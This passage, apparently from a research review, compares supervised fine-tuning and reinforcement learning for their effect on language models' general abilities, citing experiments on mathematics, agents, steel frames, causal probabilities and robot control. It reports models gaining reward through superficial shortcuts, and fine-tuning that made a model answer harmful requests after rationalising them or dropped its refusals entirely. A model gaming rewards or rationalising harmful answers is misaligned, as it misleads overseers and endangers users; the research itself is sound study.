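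*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Once a model reliably solves a problem, further training on it cannot increase coverage but still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favors. Updating the model only on problems it had not been seen to solve raised its coverage at 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The choice of problems therefore seems to explain part of the narrowing. The algorithm may also matter, since *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports broader coverage with a different training method than with GRPO.

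### Right answers from shortcuts

A model can also improve its score without learning the method that the task was meant to teach. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, studied two problems for which a program can compute the single best answer. In activity scheduling, the model must fit as many activities as possible into a timetable without overlaps. In the other problem, it must find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the longest rising sequence that can be made by deleting entries. For the list 2, 9, 4, 7, 1, 8, the answer is 2, 4, 7, 8.

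RLVR raised the scores under several reward designs, but often by reinforcing superficial heuristics instead of new reasoning strategies. For example, if the reward depended only on the length of the subsequence, a model could earn it by learning that lists of a certain size usually have an answer of about four, without finding the numbers in the subsequence. This rule would fail on unusual lists, but the failure would not show in the training score.

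The risk is greater when the answer is a single number, because the number is little evidence of how the model reached it. In forecasting, a shortcut such as repeating yesterday's price may be a sensible forecast on most days. It fails when the market changes, but if those days are rare, they barely affect a reward based on average error.

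## What decides whether general ability is lost

Whether a model loses general ability during fine-tuning seems to depend more on how developers use SFT or reinforcement learning than on which one they choose. The experiments behind the two views differ in how long training lasted, what the examples contained, which model the researchers started from and how they measured the result, and any of these differences can turn an apparent loss into a gain.

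### Stopping supervised training too early

In Huan and colleagues' experiment, SFT on mathematics badly damaged a model's ability to follow instructions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, an April 2026 re-examination, suggests that some of this damage comes from stopping training too soon. The researchers trained the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions written by a larger model, using only solutions that reached the right answer. They went through the data eight times and tested the model along the way. The table gives averages over three runs.

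| Test | Before | After 20 updates | After 80 (one pass) | After 640 (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Programming | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| Following instructions | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

Compared with its starting score, this model was worse at following instructions after one pass of SFT but four points better after eight, so the measured effect of SFT depended on when the model was tested.

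Answer length probably explains much of the dip. On the instruction-following test, the average answer grew from 3,700 tokens to 28,300 after 20 updates, then shrank back to 3,800 by the end. The model had learned to write long answers from the teacher before it learned when to stop. The limit was about 32,800 tokens, so many answers were probably cut off when scores were lowest.

Lowering the learning rate made short training more harmful. In separate one-pass runs, instruction following fell to 54.3% at the usual rate and to 40.5% at a rate five times lower. A second pass at the lower rate raised it only to 41.6%. This counts against the idea that Huan and colleagues' SFT models lost so much because their learning rate was too high. However, the slower run had also learned less mathematics, so it may have been at an earlier point in the dip. Very aggressive training did cause harm. When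 the researchers doubled the usual rate and held it constant for 16 passes, scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics.

Repeating examples also helped. With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave better results than one pass through 20,000 on most tests, including science (59.9% against 46.8%) and instruction following (63.4% against 59.8%). After one pass, instruction following had not yet recovered. CastFlow and Time-R1, the forecasting systems described earlier, each made a single pass over their SFT examples. Their examples and starting models are different, so the same dip in instruction following may not occur, but it would be worth checking.

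The re-examination still supports much of the older view. It reproduces the loss after short training, and not every model recovered with longer training. Granite-4.1-8B, a base model from IBM, fell from 55.2% to 42.3% on instruction following even after all eight passes, although its programming and science scores improved.

Safety also got worse. After training on solutions that included long reasoning, Qwen3-14B answered 53.7% of harmful requests in full, up from 20.0%. It often began its reasoning with a warning, then justified answering anyway, for example because the information was "for educational purposes". After training on the same solutions without the long reasoning, it answered 23.3% in full.

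The researchers also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. Neither method damaged instruction following, which ended at 68.9% after SFT and at 65.9% and 69.7% after two versions of GRPO. SFT did better in programming (55.1% against about 44%), but it had the benefit of a larger model's solutions, and the two methods used different amounts of computation, so this is not evidence that SFT is better in general.

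### Good and bad examples

The content of the examples mattered at least as much as the length of training. The next table shows results for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes through different datasets of about the same size. The first three datasets use the same mathematics problems.

| Training examples | Mathematics | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
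| A larger model's reasoning and solutions | 95.1% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Solutions written by people | 74.8% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Reasoning about an arithmetic game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

The human-written solutions were short and of mixed quality, and some skipped steps. Training on them lowered all three scores, even mathematics, and the scores recovered little or not at all with further training. Several earlier studies of SFT used data from this collection, so the problems they found may have come from the examples rather than the method.

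The on-policy explanation from the earlier section would predict much the same result, because another Qwen model's solutions are probably closer to what the student would write than a person's are. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the quality of the solutions from their familiarity to the student. However, long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model from a different family, worked about as well as Qwen's, which suggests that familiarity isn't the whole explanation.

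In the arithmetic game, the model combines a few numbers to reach a target. The game teaches almost no mathematics, but in its solutions the model tries an approach and goes back when it fails. This backtracking carried over to programming, while instruction following got slightly worse.

### What the model could do before training

The same data and schedule had very different effects on models of different sizes. Qwen3-1.7B got slightly worse at mathematics (58.9% to 56.2%), programming (9.1% to 7.0%) and instruction following (35.0% to 33.7%). On one number problem, it found the right candidates early but then imitated careful work without making progress, repeating the same checks until it ran out of tokens.

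In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO under poor conditions, such as only eight training problems or many incorrect answer labels. They measured how far the gains spread, which is different from whether the models lost earlier abilities.

Trained on eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum reward after about 55 updates. By then it had mostly memorized the answers, and its score on a set of hard science questions had risen by 3.9 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took about 302 updates to reach its maximum reward, and its score on the science questions rose by 10.5 points.

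Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, which suggests that it had not stopped exploring. The two models differed in what Rahman and colleagues call reasoning faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer. Many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that did not justify them. A language model judged this from the text, so the measure doesn't show how Llama or Qwen reached their answers.

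Rahman and colleagues found the same weakness when they replaced the true answers to a chosen share of problems with the model's most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved at mathematics when 70% of the labels were wrong, whereas Llama's results got worse at 50%. Llama's training reward hardly changed with the share of wrong labels, so it was learning false answers about as easily as true ones.

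To test whether the starting point was responsible, they prepared the base version of Llama-3.2-3B in different ways before reinforcement learning. SFT on 43,500 problems with full reasoning made its written steps more faithful and allowed it to improve from only eight problems. SFT on the same problems with only the final solutions did neither. The best results came from first training the model on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. SFT on another model's reasoning, which is a risk to old skills under the on-policy explanation, therefore allowed this model to learn something general from reinforcement learning.

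Unlike the false labels here, which were consistently wrong, the noise in recorded prices partly averages out. The check on reasoning still seems useful for forecasting. Before starting reinforcement learning, a developer could read a sample of rollouts and see whether the reasoning in each supports the final number. Time-R1 might do poorly on this check, because its SFT examples explain outcomes in hindsight.

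### What SFT protects and what it exposes

Supervised training can also change which skills later reinforcement learning damages. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an agent, meaning it took a series of actions and saw the result of each. The tasks were shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), pushing a box through a maze (Sokoban), household chores (ALFWorld) and laboratory work (SciWorld).

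The researchers prepared two starting models. One had only 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop, because the original model almost never succeeded there. The other had SFT on shopping, household and laboratory tasks, but not on Sokoban. They then trained each model on a single task with 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates on tasks left out of this last stage, with the relative change in brackets.

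| Trained on | Tested on | In the SFT data? | Start without SFT | Start with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4% → 15.0% (−56.4%) | 38.3% → 34.0% (−11.2%) |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 10.8% (−58.1%) | 21.9% → 17.0% (−22.4%) |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 12.8% (+2.4%) | 14.1% → 9.0% (−36.2%) |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 14.0% (+12.0%) | 14.1% → 9.8% (−30.5%) |

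SFT made the skills it covered more durable but left the model's Sokoban performance more fragile. Right after SFT, the model scored slightly higher on Sokoban than the model without SFT, and its score fell only during reinforcement learning. A developer who tests for forgetting between the two stages could miss this loss.

The household and shopping examples in the SFT data came from the model's own attempts, including failed ones. The protection therefore came partly from text the model generated, which fits the on-policy explanation.

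These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the largest percentages need careful interpretation. The 56.4% fall is a drop of 19 percentage points in a skill the model had acquired only 20 training steps earlier, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would erase half of a long-established ability. The Sokoban losses are only four or five points from a low starting level.

Written reasoning also mattered. After reinforcement learning on ALFWorld's household tasks, the model that had been through SFT succeeded in 30.5% of shopping tasks if it reasoned before acting, but a version trained and tested without reasoning succeeded in only 1.0%. Both had learned the household tasks well. Training a model to write only a number may carry a similar risk, although an agent that must plan several actions may depend on reasoning more than a forecaster does.

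The training task also affected how much other skills suffered. Training on Sokoban and SciWorld, which need long plans and give the model a lot to read at each step, did less harm than training on ALFWorld. To test the effect of having more to read, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to what the model saw. For the model with SFT trained on WebShop, this raised the success rate on household tasks from 17.0% to 25.8%. Larger gains on the training task did not necessarily bring larger losses on other tasks. Doubling the length of Sokoban training nearly doubled the improvement in Sokoban, while shopping success rose slightly, from 34.0% to 36.9%.

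### The same training, opposite results

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found a more encouraging result with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained the models with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested them in four others. On average, scores in the untrained environments rose by 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger.

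The exceptions are large. After training on BabyAI, a simple grid world, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the model learned to rely on the list of possible actions that BabyAI provides at every step. That may be right for the larger model, but it can't by itself explain why the same training, with the same lists, raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

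Training in several environments one after another caused little forgetting. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.5 on WebShop after training on it, and 86.3 after further training on TextCraft, a crafting game. After five environments in a row, its results were close to those of a model trained on all five together, with somewhat more forgetting in ALFWorld and a search task. Luo and colleagues saw much larger losses when they trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence. The models, tasks and training settings all differ, so neither result is necessarily typical of reinforcement learning.

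### Lost knowledge or a lost habit

A fall in a test score does not show what the model has lost. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to find out in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, with details such as a birthday, university and employer, and trained a new model on the biographies of 100,000 of them. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and afterwards trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

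Within 150 updates, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half, where it got at least 96% right. The retraining did not include those answers, so the model must still have known them. It had lost what they call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of question.

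Changes in the model's weights supported this account. The first 150 updates moved the weights along much the same directions as the earlier training in answering questions, which suggests that the new training was undoing the earlier training. Later updates went in different directions. When Zheng and colleagues froze the model's lower layers, final accuracy on the old questions was as high as 44%, compared with 11% without freezing.

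A loss described as "spurious" can still do harm. In another test, ten examples that recast a chat model as a completely obedient assistant cut its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to zero. Ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. The model evidently still had the ability to refuse, but in between it behaved as if it had lost it. Facts about invented people are easy to recover and check, so the experiment that used them doesn't show that a model can regain judgment or planning skill as quickly.

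### Scores that cannot be compared

Some apparent changes in general ability come from the test itself. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should treat claimed gains in reasoning as provisional until they have ruled out a few common errors. The same errors can distort measurements of forgetting.

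Comparing a model before and after training can be misleading if the two versions get different numbers of attempts. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so comparing one attempt before training with the best of eight afterwards would show a gain of 63 points even if training had changed nothing. Averaging many single attempts makes the estimate steadier without inflating it.

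Prompts, sampling settings and chance also affect measured scores. Tu and colleagues retested public models under uniform conditions. One model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from the published 46.7% to 30.9%. Other scores hardly changed, and some rose. They estimate that random seeds and sampling settings alone can shift a score by 3 to 5 points on an exam this short.

Another error is to test a model on questions that it saw in its original training. To check for this, Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each problem's text and tested whether they could complete the text and give the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 58% of MATH-500 but for none of the 2025 AIME, which was newer than the model. A Llama model did so for 2.8% of MATH-500. The AIME is also much harder, so the contrast exaggerates the role of memory, but 58% is hard to explain without it. Many of the studies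 in this debate use Qwen models and MATH-500, so a change in score after fine-tuning may reflect how well the model recalls answers it has already seen.

A model can also score higher by answering more often. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 2,492, while a version trained to reason with reinforcement learning left 63 unanswered. On questions that both attempted, accuracy was almost the same (17.4% and 17.1%). A version trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers changed in the same way, so this effect is not specific to reinforcement learning. The count of unanswered questions includes answers that the scoring program could not read, which are a fault in the model, as well as honest admissions of ignorance, which are often desirable.

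An average score can completely hide a loss in one environment. After Xi and colleagues trained their smaller model on BabyAI, its average score in the other four environments rose by 1.4 points. Its WebShop score rose by 13.1 points, but its ALFWorld score fell by about two thirds, from 13.2 to 4.5.

### A before-and-after test

A fair test for a numerical forecaster could work as follows:

1. Before training, choose tests of abilities that the forecaster's users might need, such as following instructions, programming, reading, factual knowledge and refusing harmful requests. At least one test should be newer than the model. The original model should score well above guessing and well below 100%, so that the score has room to move both ways.
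2. Save the original model, several versions from the SFT stage, and several from reinforcement learning. One version is not enough, because abilities can dip and recover during SFT, and damage from SFT may appear only in the next stage.
3. Compare SFT and reinforcement learning at the same forecasting error. Otherwise, the method that taught the model less may look safer.
4. Give every version the same prompts, sampling settings, number of attempts and token limit. The limit should be generous, and the results should include how many answers reached it.
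5. Count wrong answers, unreadable answers and refusals to answer separately. Then repeat the test with a few worked examples in the prompt, for all versions including the original. If the gap closes, the model has probably lost a format and not a skill.
6. If a gap remains, give both the original and the trained model the same short refresher on other questions of that kind. A loss that survives this is more serious, though the developer should still report the score from before the refresher, because that is the model people would use.
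7. Repeat the training at least three times with different random seeds, and publish each test's result separately.

It also helps to compare the two models question by question. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and training makes the model fail 50 it used to get right and solve 30 it used to get wrong. The net change is −2 points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{50+30}/1000$, or 0.9 points, so the fall is probably real. If the developer knew only the two overall scores, say 60% and 58%, the standard error would be about 2.2 points and the same fall would look like noise. The 50 lost questions are also worth examining, since they may all need the same skill.

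Few of the experiments described so far would fully meet this standard. Repeating the training is the most expensive part, but a developer with a limited budget could cut the number of tests before the number of runs, because a single run can't show whether a loss came from the method or from chance.

### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in the SFT re-examination has 27 billion parameters, and the two agent studies and the weak-supervision study stop at 8 billion, so none of them tests whether its trends continue in larger models. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones recovered better from SFT, which might suggest that the strongest models hardly forget at all.

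A model's size alone does not reliably predict whether it will lose general ability. InternLM2.5-20B lost four points on instruction following after the same SFT that improved Qwen3-14B, and only the larger of Xi and colleagues' models collapsed on WebShop. What a model learned in its original training seems to matter as much as its size.

Tu and colleagues also tested a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, on their factual questions. It answered more of them than DeepSeek-V3, was more accurate on those both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), and was better calibrated. The smaller Qwen models had become no more accurate and were slightly worse calibrated. But R1 went through several rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning on varied data, so its better result can't be attributed to its size, or to reinforcement learning alone.

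Most of the experiments in this debate involved training a model on one narrow subject and then checking for losses in others. The results therefore apply most directly to someone training an open model of a few billion parameters only to forecast. The size of the losses in small models is weak evidence of what to expect when a frontier developer mixes many subjects in training, but the measurement errors can occur at any scale.

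## What studies of numerical training show about general ability

Models trained to output measured or predicted quantities can learn skills that work only on one task, or even only in one answer format. The training settings can also matter more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. Both findings agree with the evidence from mathematics. Studies of these models mostly test tasks close to the training task, and few check whether the model can still do unrelated work. It is therefore largely unknown whether the losses seen after mathematics training also occur in forecasting models.

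### Seven ways to teach a model about a steel frame

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OraclePhys*, used SFT to train Qwen3-8B on written descriptions of steel building frames under a sideways load. Each description lists the columns, beams, braces, joints and any damage. A finite-element solver, which is a program that calculates how a structure deforms, provides exact answers. It computes the drift of each storey:

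$$\delta_k = \frac{u_k-u_{k-1}}{h_k}$$

Here $u_k$ is how far floor $k$ moves sideways and $h_k$ is the height of the storey below it. If that floor moves 30 millimeters, the floor beneath moves 18 millimeters, and the storey is 4,000 millimeters high, the drift is 0.003. The main test is to find the storey with the largest drift.

Li and colleagues prepared seven versions of about 3,800 training examples, with the same descriptions but a different question and answer at the end. The models trained on frames with three or four storeys and were tested on frames with five or six, where guessing would find the right storey about 18% of the time. The table shows how often each model found the right storey. The last column comes from one training run per model.

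| Answers used in training | Asked for a ranking | Asked for a ranking, with two worked examples | Asked in its own trained format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25% | 30% | – |
| Ranking of all storeys by drift | 86% | 74% | 89% |
| The storey with the largest drift | 85% | 75% | 88% |
| The drift of every storey | 52% | 64% | 89% |
| The drift of one randomly chosen storey | 56% | 56% | – |
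| The largest drift, without its storey | 56% | 50% | – |
| Whether the frame passes a drift limit | 15% | 32% | – |
| Rankings in random order | 24% | 37% | – |

The model trained on rankings learned to identify the storey that drifted most. The model trained on the largest drift learned this only partly, and the one trained on pass-or-fail answers showed no measurable improvement. In one test frame, storey 3 had the lightest columns but was braced, while storey 5 had no braces and drifted most. The model trained on rankings ordered all five storeys correctly. The untrained model and the one trained on the largest drift both put storey 3 first, and the pass-or-fail model listed the storeys from 1 to 5.

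The amount of information in the answer doesn't explain these differences. Naming one of four storeys takes two bits, while a three-digit drift value can carry about ten, yet the model learned far more about where the frame deforms from training on the name. The name directly identifies the storey that matters, whereas the model has to work that out from the largest drift. Training on the largest drift partly succeeded, but the result was fragile. With two worked examples, a Llama model trained this way found the storey 25% of the time, compared with 19% before training, which is too small a gain to rely on.

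### Skills that depend on how the question is asked

When Li and colleagues picked the largest drift predicted by the model trained on every storey's drift, it was at the storey that drifts most in 89% of frames. When they asked the same model for a ranking, it was right in only 52%. The model had learned which storey drifts most, but could not reliably give that answer in another format.

Testing in a single format can make training look harmful when it isn't. Without worked examples, the pass-or-fail model scored 15%, compared with 25% for the untrained model. Adding two worked examples of a ranking removed the difference.

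Whether ranking practice appears to have damaged numerical estimation also depends on the prompt. Li and colleagues asked the ranking model to estimate the drift of every storey, which it had never practised. Without examples, its median relative error was 0.93, worse than the untrained model's 0.73. With two examples, its error was 0.87, much better than the untrained model's 1.92. None of these estimates is useful, since a model that always answered zero would have an error of 1.

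The model also did worse on altered frames when the prompt didn't describe them in full. After a second round of SFT on harder frames, it was right 68% of the time with a full description, but only 53% of the time when given the original frame and one sentence such as "add a brace to story 3". Further training on such instructions, with either SFT or GRPO, closed the gap.

### From steel frames to heat

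The ranking model did well on new versions of its own task. When Li and colleagues reworded the descriptions, it found the right storey in 85% of frames. After two changes in a row to the same frame, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 13% for the untrained model.

The ranking model failed on a second subject that the researchers had built to resemble the first. The new task was to rank the rows of a heated plate by peak temperature, with rows in place of storeys and cooling cells in place of braces. The model still answered in the right format, but it found the hottest row only 13% of the time, below the 19% expected from guessing. A model trained directly on the heat problems reached 89%, so the heat task could be learned.

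This is clear evidence that the skill did not transfer, but weak evidence of forgetting, because the untrained model found the hottest row only 25% of the time and so had little ability to lose. Hu and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and programming had a similar result, with gains that often did not extend beyond the training domain. Here the gains did not transfer even though the two tasks had the same structure.

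### SFT and GRPO with the same settings

Li and colleagues also used the solver to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the ranking model and trained on harder frames, in which the position of the weak storey was less predictable. SFT copied the solver's rankings. GRPO received a reward for each ranking it sampled:

$$r = 0.6\cdot\frac{\rho+1}{2}+0.4\cdot c$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation with the correct order, and $c$ is 1 if the first storey is right and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 1, and an unreadable one scores −0.5.

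With each method's usual settings, SFT reached 71.6% on 1,800 new questions about harder frames, while GRPO reached 62.9%, barely above the starting model's 62.2%. But SFT had a learning rate 100 times higher, larger batches and a second pass through the data, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the same problems, number of steps and learning rate for both methods. The last two columns show accuracy on the easier frames from the first round of training.

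| Learning rate | Harder frames, SFT | Harder frames, GRPO | Easier frames, SFT | Easier frames, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this round | 62.2% | 62.2% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 63.7% | 62.9% | 89.3% | – |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.6% | 64.0% | 88.0% | 72.0% |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 67.2% | 57.1% | 87.3% | 53.3% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 66.2% | 43.4% | 82.7% | 40.7% |

At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, SFT and GRPO scored within three points of each other on the harder frames. Of the original 8.7-point gap, 5.0 points came from SFT's larger batches and extra pass, 1.1 from GRPO's low learning rate, and only 2.6 from the method itself. This supports the earlier warning from mathematics that apparent differences between SFT and reinforcement learning may come from their training settings.

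The results for the easier frames contradict the usual ranking, in which GRPO loses less of its earlier accuracy than SFT. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, GRPO lost 17 points of its earlier accuracy and SFT lost less than one point, although SFT learned slightly more. At the highest learning rate, GRPO lost more than half of its earlier accuracy.

The on-policy explanation can account for part of this. SFT's examples were bare rankings in a format the starting model already wrote, so they didn't push it toward unfamiliar text the way a teacher's long mathematical solutions can. But that explanation doesn't show why GRPO did so much damage. One possible reason is that the KL penalty measured distance from the untrained Qwen model instead of the ranking model, so any pull it exerted was toward a model that could not do the task. At the two highest rates, models trained with GRPO also sometimes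 wrote answers that ran on until they reached the length limit.

Each matched result comes from one training run, and the same learning rate can produce updates of different sizes in the two methods. Li and colleagues did not try the measures that developers use to stabilize GRPO at high rates, such as a stronger KL penalty or a gradual start. The easier frames are closely related to the harder ones, so the experiment tests whether a model keeps an earlier version of a skill and can't show which method better preserves the ability to write code or follow instructions.

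### A model that could no longer finish reasoning

One result from the steel-frame experiments concerns a more general ability, Qwen3-8B's optional mode of reasoning at length before it answers. When Li and colleagues had the model use this mode after SFT on bare rankings, every response reached the length limit before the reasoning ended. They give no figure for the original model under the same limit, so the size of the change is uncertain.

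They repaired the reasoning mode with 4,000 short explanations that a program generated from each frame's features. The model then finished its reasoning in about 170 tokens, but its accuracy on harder frames without reasoning fell from 74.7% to 67.3%. Turning reasoning on brought no significant improvement. An engineer who wants only rankings could therefore leave the mode broken without losing anything, but doing so might be a serious problem for someone who also uses the model for programming or planning.

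### Probabilities in causal graphs

Exact answers are also available for questions about probability. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave models a network of ten yes-or-no variables, with tables showing how each depends on others. The model had to calculate the probability of one variable in three kinds of question:

- An association question gives an observation. If the grass is wet, how likely is it that it rained?
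- An intervention question changes something from outside. If someone wets the grass with a hose, how likely is it that it rained?
- A counterfactual question combines the two. The grass is wet, but how likely is it that it would be wet if it had not rained?

RLVR gave a reward of 0.8 for probabilities that matched the correct ones to two decimal places and up to 0.2 for the format. The RLVR models reasoned before they answered, while the SFT models learned to write the probabilities directly. The table shows accuracy on the kind of question each Qwen2.5 model was trained on, counting answers within 0.01 as correct.

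| Model size | Intervention, RLVR and SFT | Association, RLVR and SFT | Counterfactual, RLVR and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 50.0% and 56.4% | 26.3% and 36.0% | 7.0% and 10.7% |
| 7 billion | 90.4% and 58.2% | 57.4% and 40.4% | 13.6% and 15.3% |
| 32 billion | 97.4% and 69.8% | 78.0% and 48.0% | 16.4% and 18.1% |

RLVR did better than SFT with the two larger models on intervention and association questions. SFT did better with the smallest model. Neither method taught the models much about counterfactuals. RLVR's advantage came from questions that require several steps. With 7-billion-parameter models, both methods led to about 99% correct answers on the easiest intervention questions, but on medium-difficulty ones RLVR scored 92% and SFT 13%.

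Part of that advantage comes from reasoning itself. Before any training, the 32-billion-parameter model got 89.4% of intervention questions right when it reasoned first, compared with 69.8% after SFT on direct answers. About 20 points of RLVR's 28-point lead therefore existed before RLVR began. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 51.0% with reasoning, and RLVR added almost 40 points.

The strict marking also favors RLVR because it counts approximate answers as wrong. Lu and colleagues found that SFT models often gave roughly the right probability, which could still be useful in a forecast.

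The larger models' training carried over to other kinds of question. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on association questions answered 87.5% of intervention questions correctly after RLVR and 60.7% after SFT. Transfer from intervention to association questions was weaker, with 39.7% answered correctly after RLVR and 34.7% after SFT.

Training on counterfactual questions raised the 7-billion-parameter RLVR model's accuracy on intervention questions from 51.0% to 86.3%, even though the model hardly learned to answer counterfactual questions. This is probably because the hypothetical change makes no difference to the answer in many counterfactual questions, so the model would often have been rewarded for ordinary probability calculations. The accuracy figures in the table exclude such questions. With them included, the model answered 66% of counterfactual questions correctly.

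Before RLVR, the smallest model tried to calculate the probabilities step by step but rarely succeeded. Afterwards, it often stated an answer with no calculation at all. Larger models kept calculating, made fewer errors and more often dealt with one or two variables at a time. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that the gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics depend on how well the model reasons at the start. A numerical reward could therefore train a small forecaster to skip reasoning altogether if its reasoning seldom leads to a good number.

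### Better calibration on other questions

OpenForecaster provides the most encouraging evidence about general benchmarks. Its training rewarded correct answers about news events and well-calibrated confidence in those answers. Chandak and colleagues tested it without news articles on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), and found that calibration improved on all three.

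Calibration can improve while accuracy falls. A model that is right 40% of the time and always states 80% confidence has a calibration error of 40 points. If training lowers both its accuracy and its stated confidence to 35%, the error disappears. Chandak and colleagues chart accuracy on general benchmarks separately, and their conclusion about other domains is about calibration.

A model may not need to learn any more science to become better calibrated on science questions. If it was overconfident about everything, learning to be more cautious about the news could improve its calibration on other subjects too. This would still be valuable, because a user could tell the model to answer "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10%.

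Other gains from the training were mostly limited to the question format used. In a smaller experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 open-ended questions and another on 20,000 yes-or-no questions. Open-ended training raised the Brier score on open-ended questions, where higher is better, from −0.009 to 0.086, while yes-or-no training raised it only to 0.004. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve yes-or-no forecasts. A mixture gave the best compromise, and the final training set included both.

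The researchers also checked whether the model's long-term forecasts agreed with one another. For example, a forecaster that gives an event a 60% chance should give a 40% chance to its not happening. A trader could exploit some inconsistencies by betting against the forecasts, and the average size of these inconsistencies fell by 15% after training. It fell by 75% for forecasts that two events would both happen, but grew by 46% for forecasts of an event and its opposite. The model therefore got worse at following one of the simplest rules of probability, even though its forecasts improved overall.

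### A robot controller that stopped answering questions

The most extreme loss comes from robotics. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that understand images and text to control robots. After training on robot data alone, Qwen3-VL-4B's score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if particular objects appear in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. The score still fell steeply when they mixed in an equal amount of general question-and-answer data.

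POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, and is weak evidence of whether it could still recognize the objects.

Robot movements are numbers, but a robot controller may not write them as text. In TwinBrainVLA, the language model passes its internal activations to a second network, which gradually turns random noise into a sequence of movements. The training method is called flow matching. It mixes random noise $a_0$ with a recorded movement $a_1$ and trains the second network, $v$, to predict the direction from one to the other:

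$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|v(a_t,t,H)-(a_1-a_0)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the mixture at stage $t$, and $H$ is the language model's activations. If the noise for one joint is 0.2 and the recorded movement is 1.0, the network should predict 0.8. The error adjusts both networks, but nothing in the loss requires the language model to keep writing readable text.

CastFlow and OpenForecaster write words and numbers with the same output they use for everything else, so their training at least keeps that output in use. The robot model learned to produce numbers in a way that bypasses text, and it did so by imitating recorded movements, without reinforcement learning. Its collapse suggests that this kind of supervised training is risky, but it is a poor guide to how much a text-based forecaster would forget.

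### The missing tests

Neither OraclePhys nor *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* tested its models on general benchmarks. The second study, which introduced DAR, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on an artificial curve for inputs between −6 and 6, then tested it on inputs outside that range. DAR followed the curve better there than SFT or a squared-error reward did. This was the study's closest thing to a test of transfer, but it used the same task with larger inputs.

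The results described earlier for CastFlow, Time-R1 and Cast-R1 measure forecasting error, so they can't show whether those models still follow instructions or write code. CastFlow's trained model only writes forecasts, so users might never notice a loss of general ability. But Cast-R1 also chooses its own tools, so a loss like the one Cheng and colleagues found in Qwen's tool calls could affect its forecasts.

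The losses seen in mathematics are most likely to recur in forecasting models that imitate another model's long reasoning, as CastFlow and Time-R1 do. The steel-frame experiment suggests that a model that learns to write only its answer may instead lose the ability to reason first. Both predictions would be easy to test, since the trained models already exist and need no further training.

These tests matter because a specialized program can often do the numerical part just as well. On the harder steel frames, the final trained model found the right storey 73% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.8, a much more general model. But a small neural network built for the task, which read the frame as structured data, also scored 73%, and the specialized model Uni-Mol beat DAR on molecules. If a language model's predictions are no more accurate, the main reason to choose it is that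 it can also read reports, explain its forecast and take instructions. Neither study measured those abilities after training.

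## Ways to keep general ability

The surest way to protect a language model's other abilities is to leave that model unchanged and train a separate one to forecast.

### Training a separate forecaster

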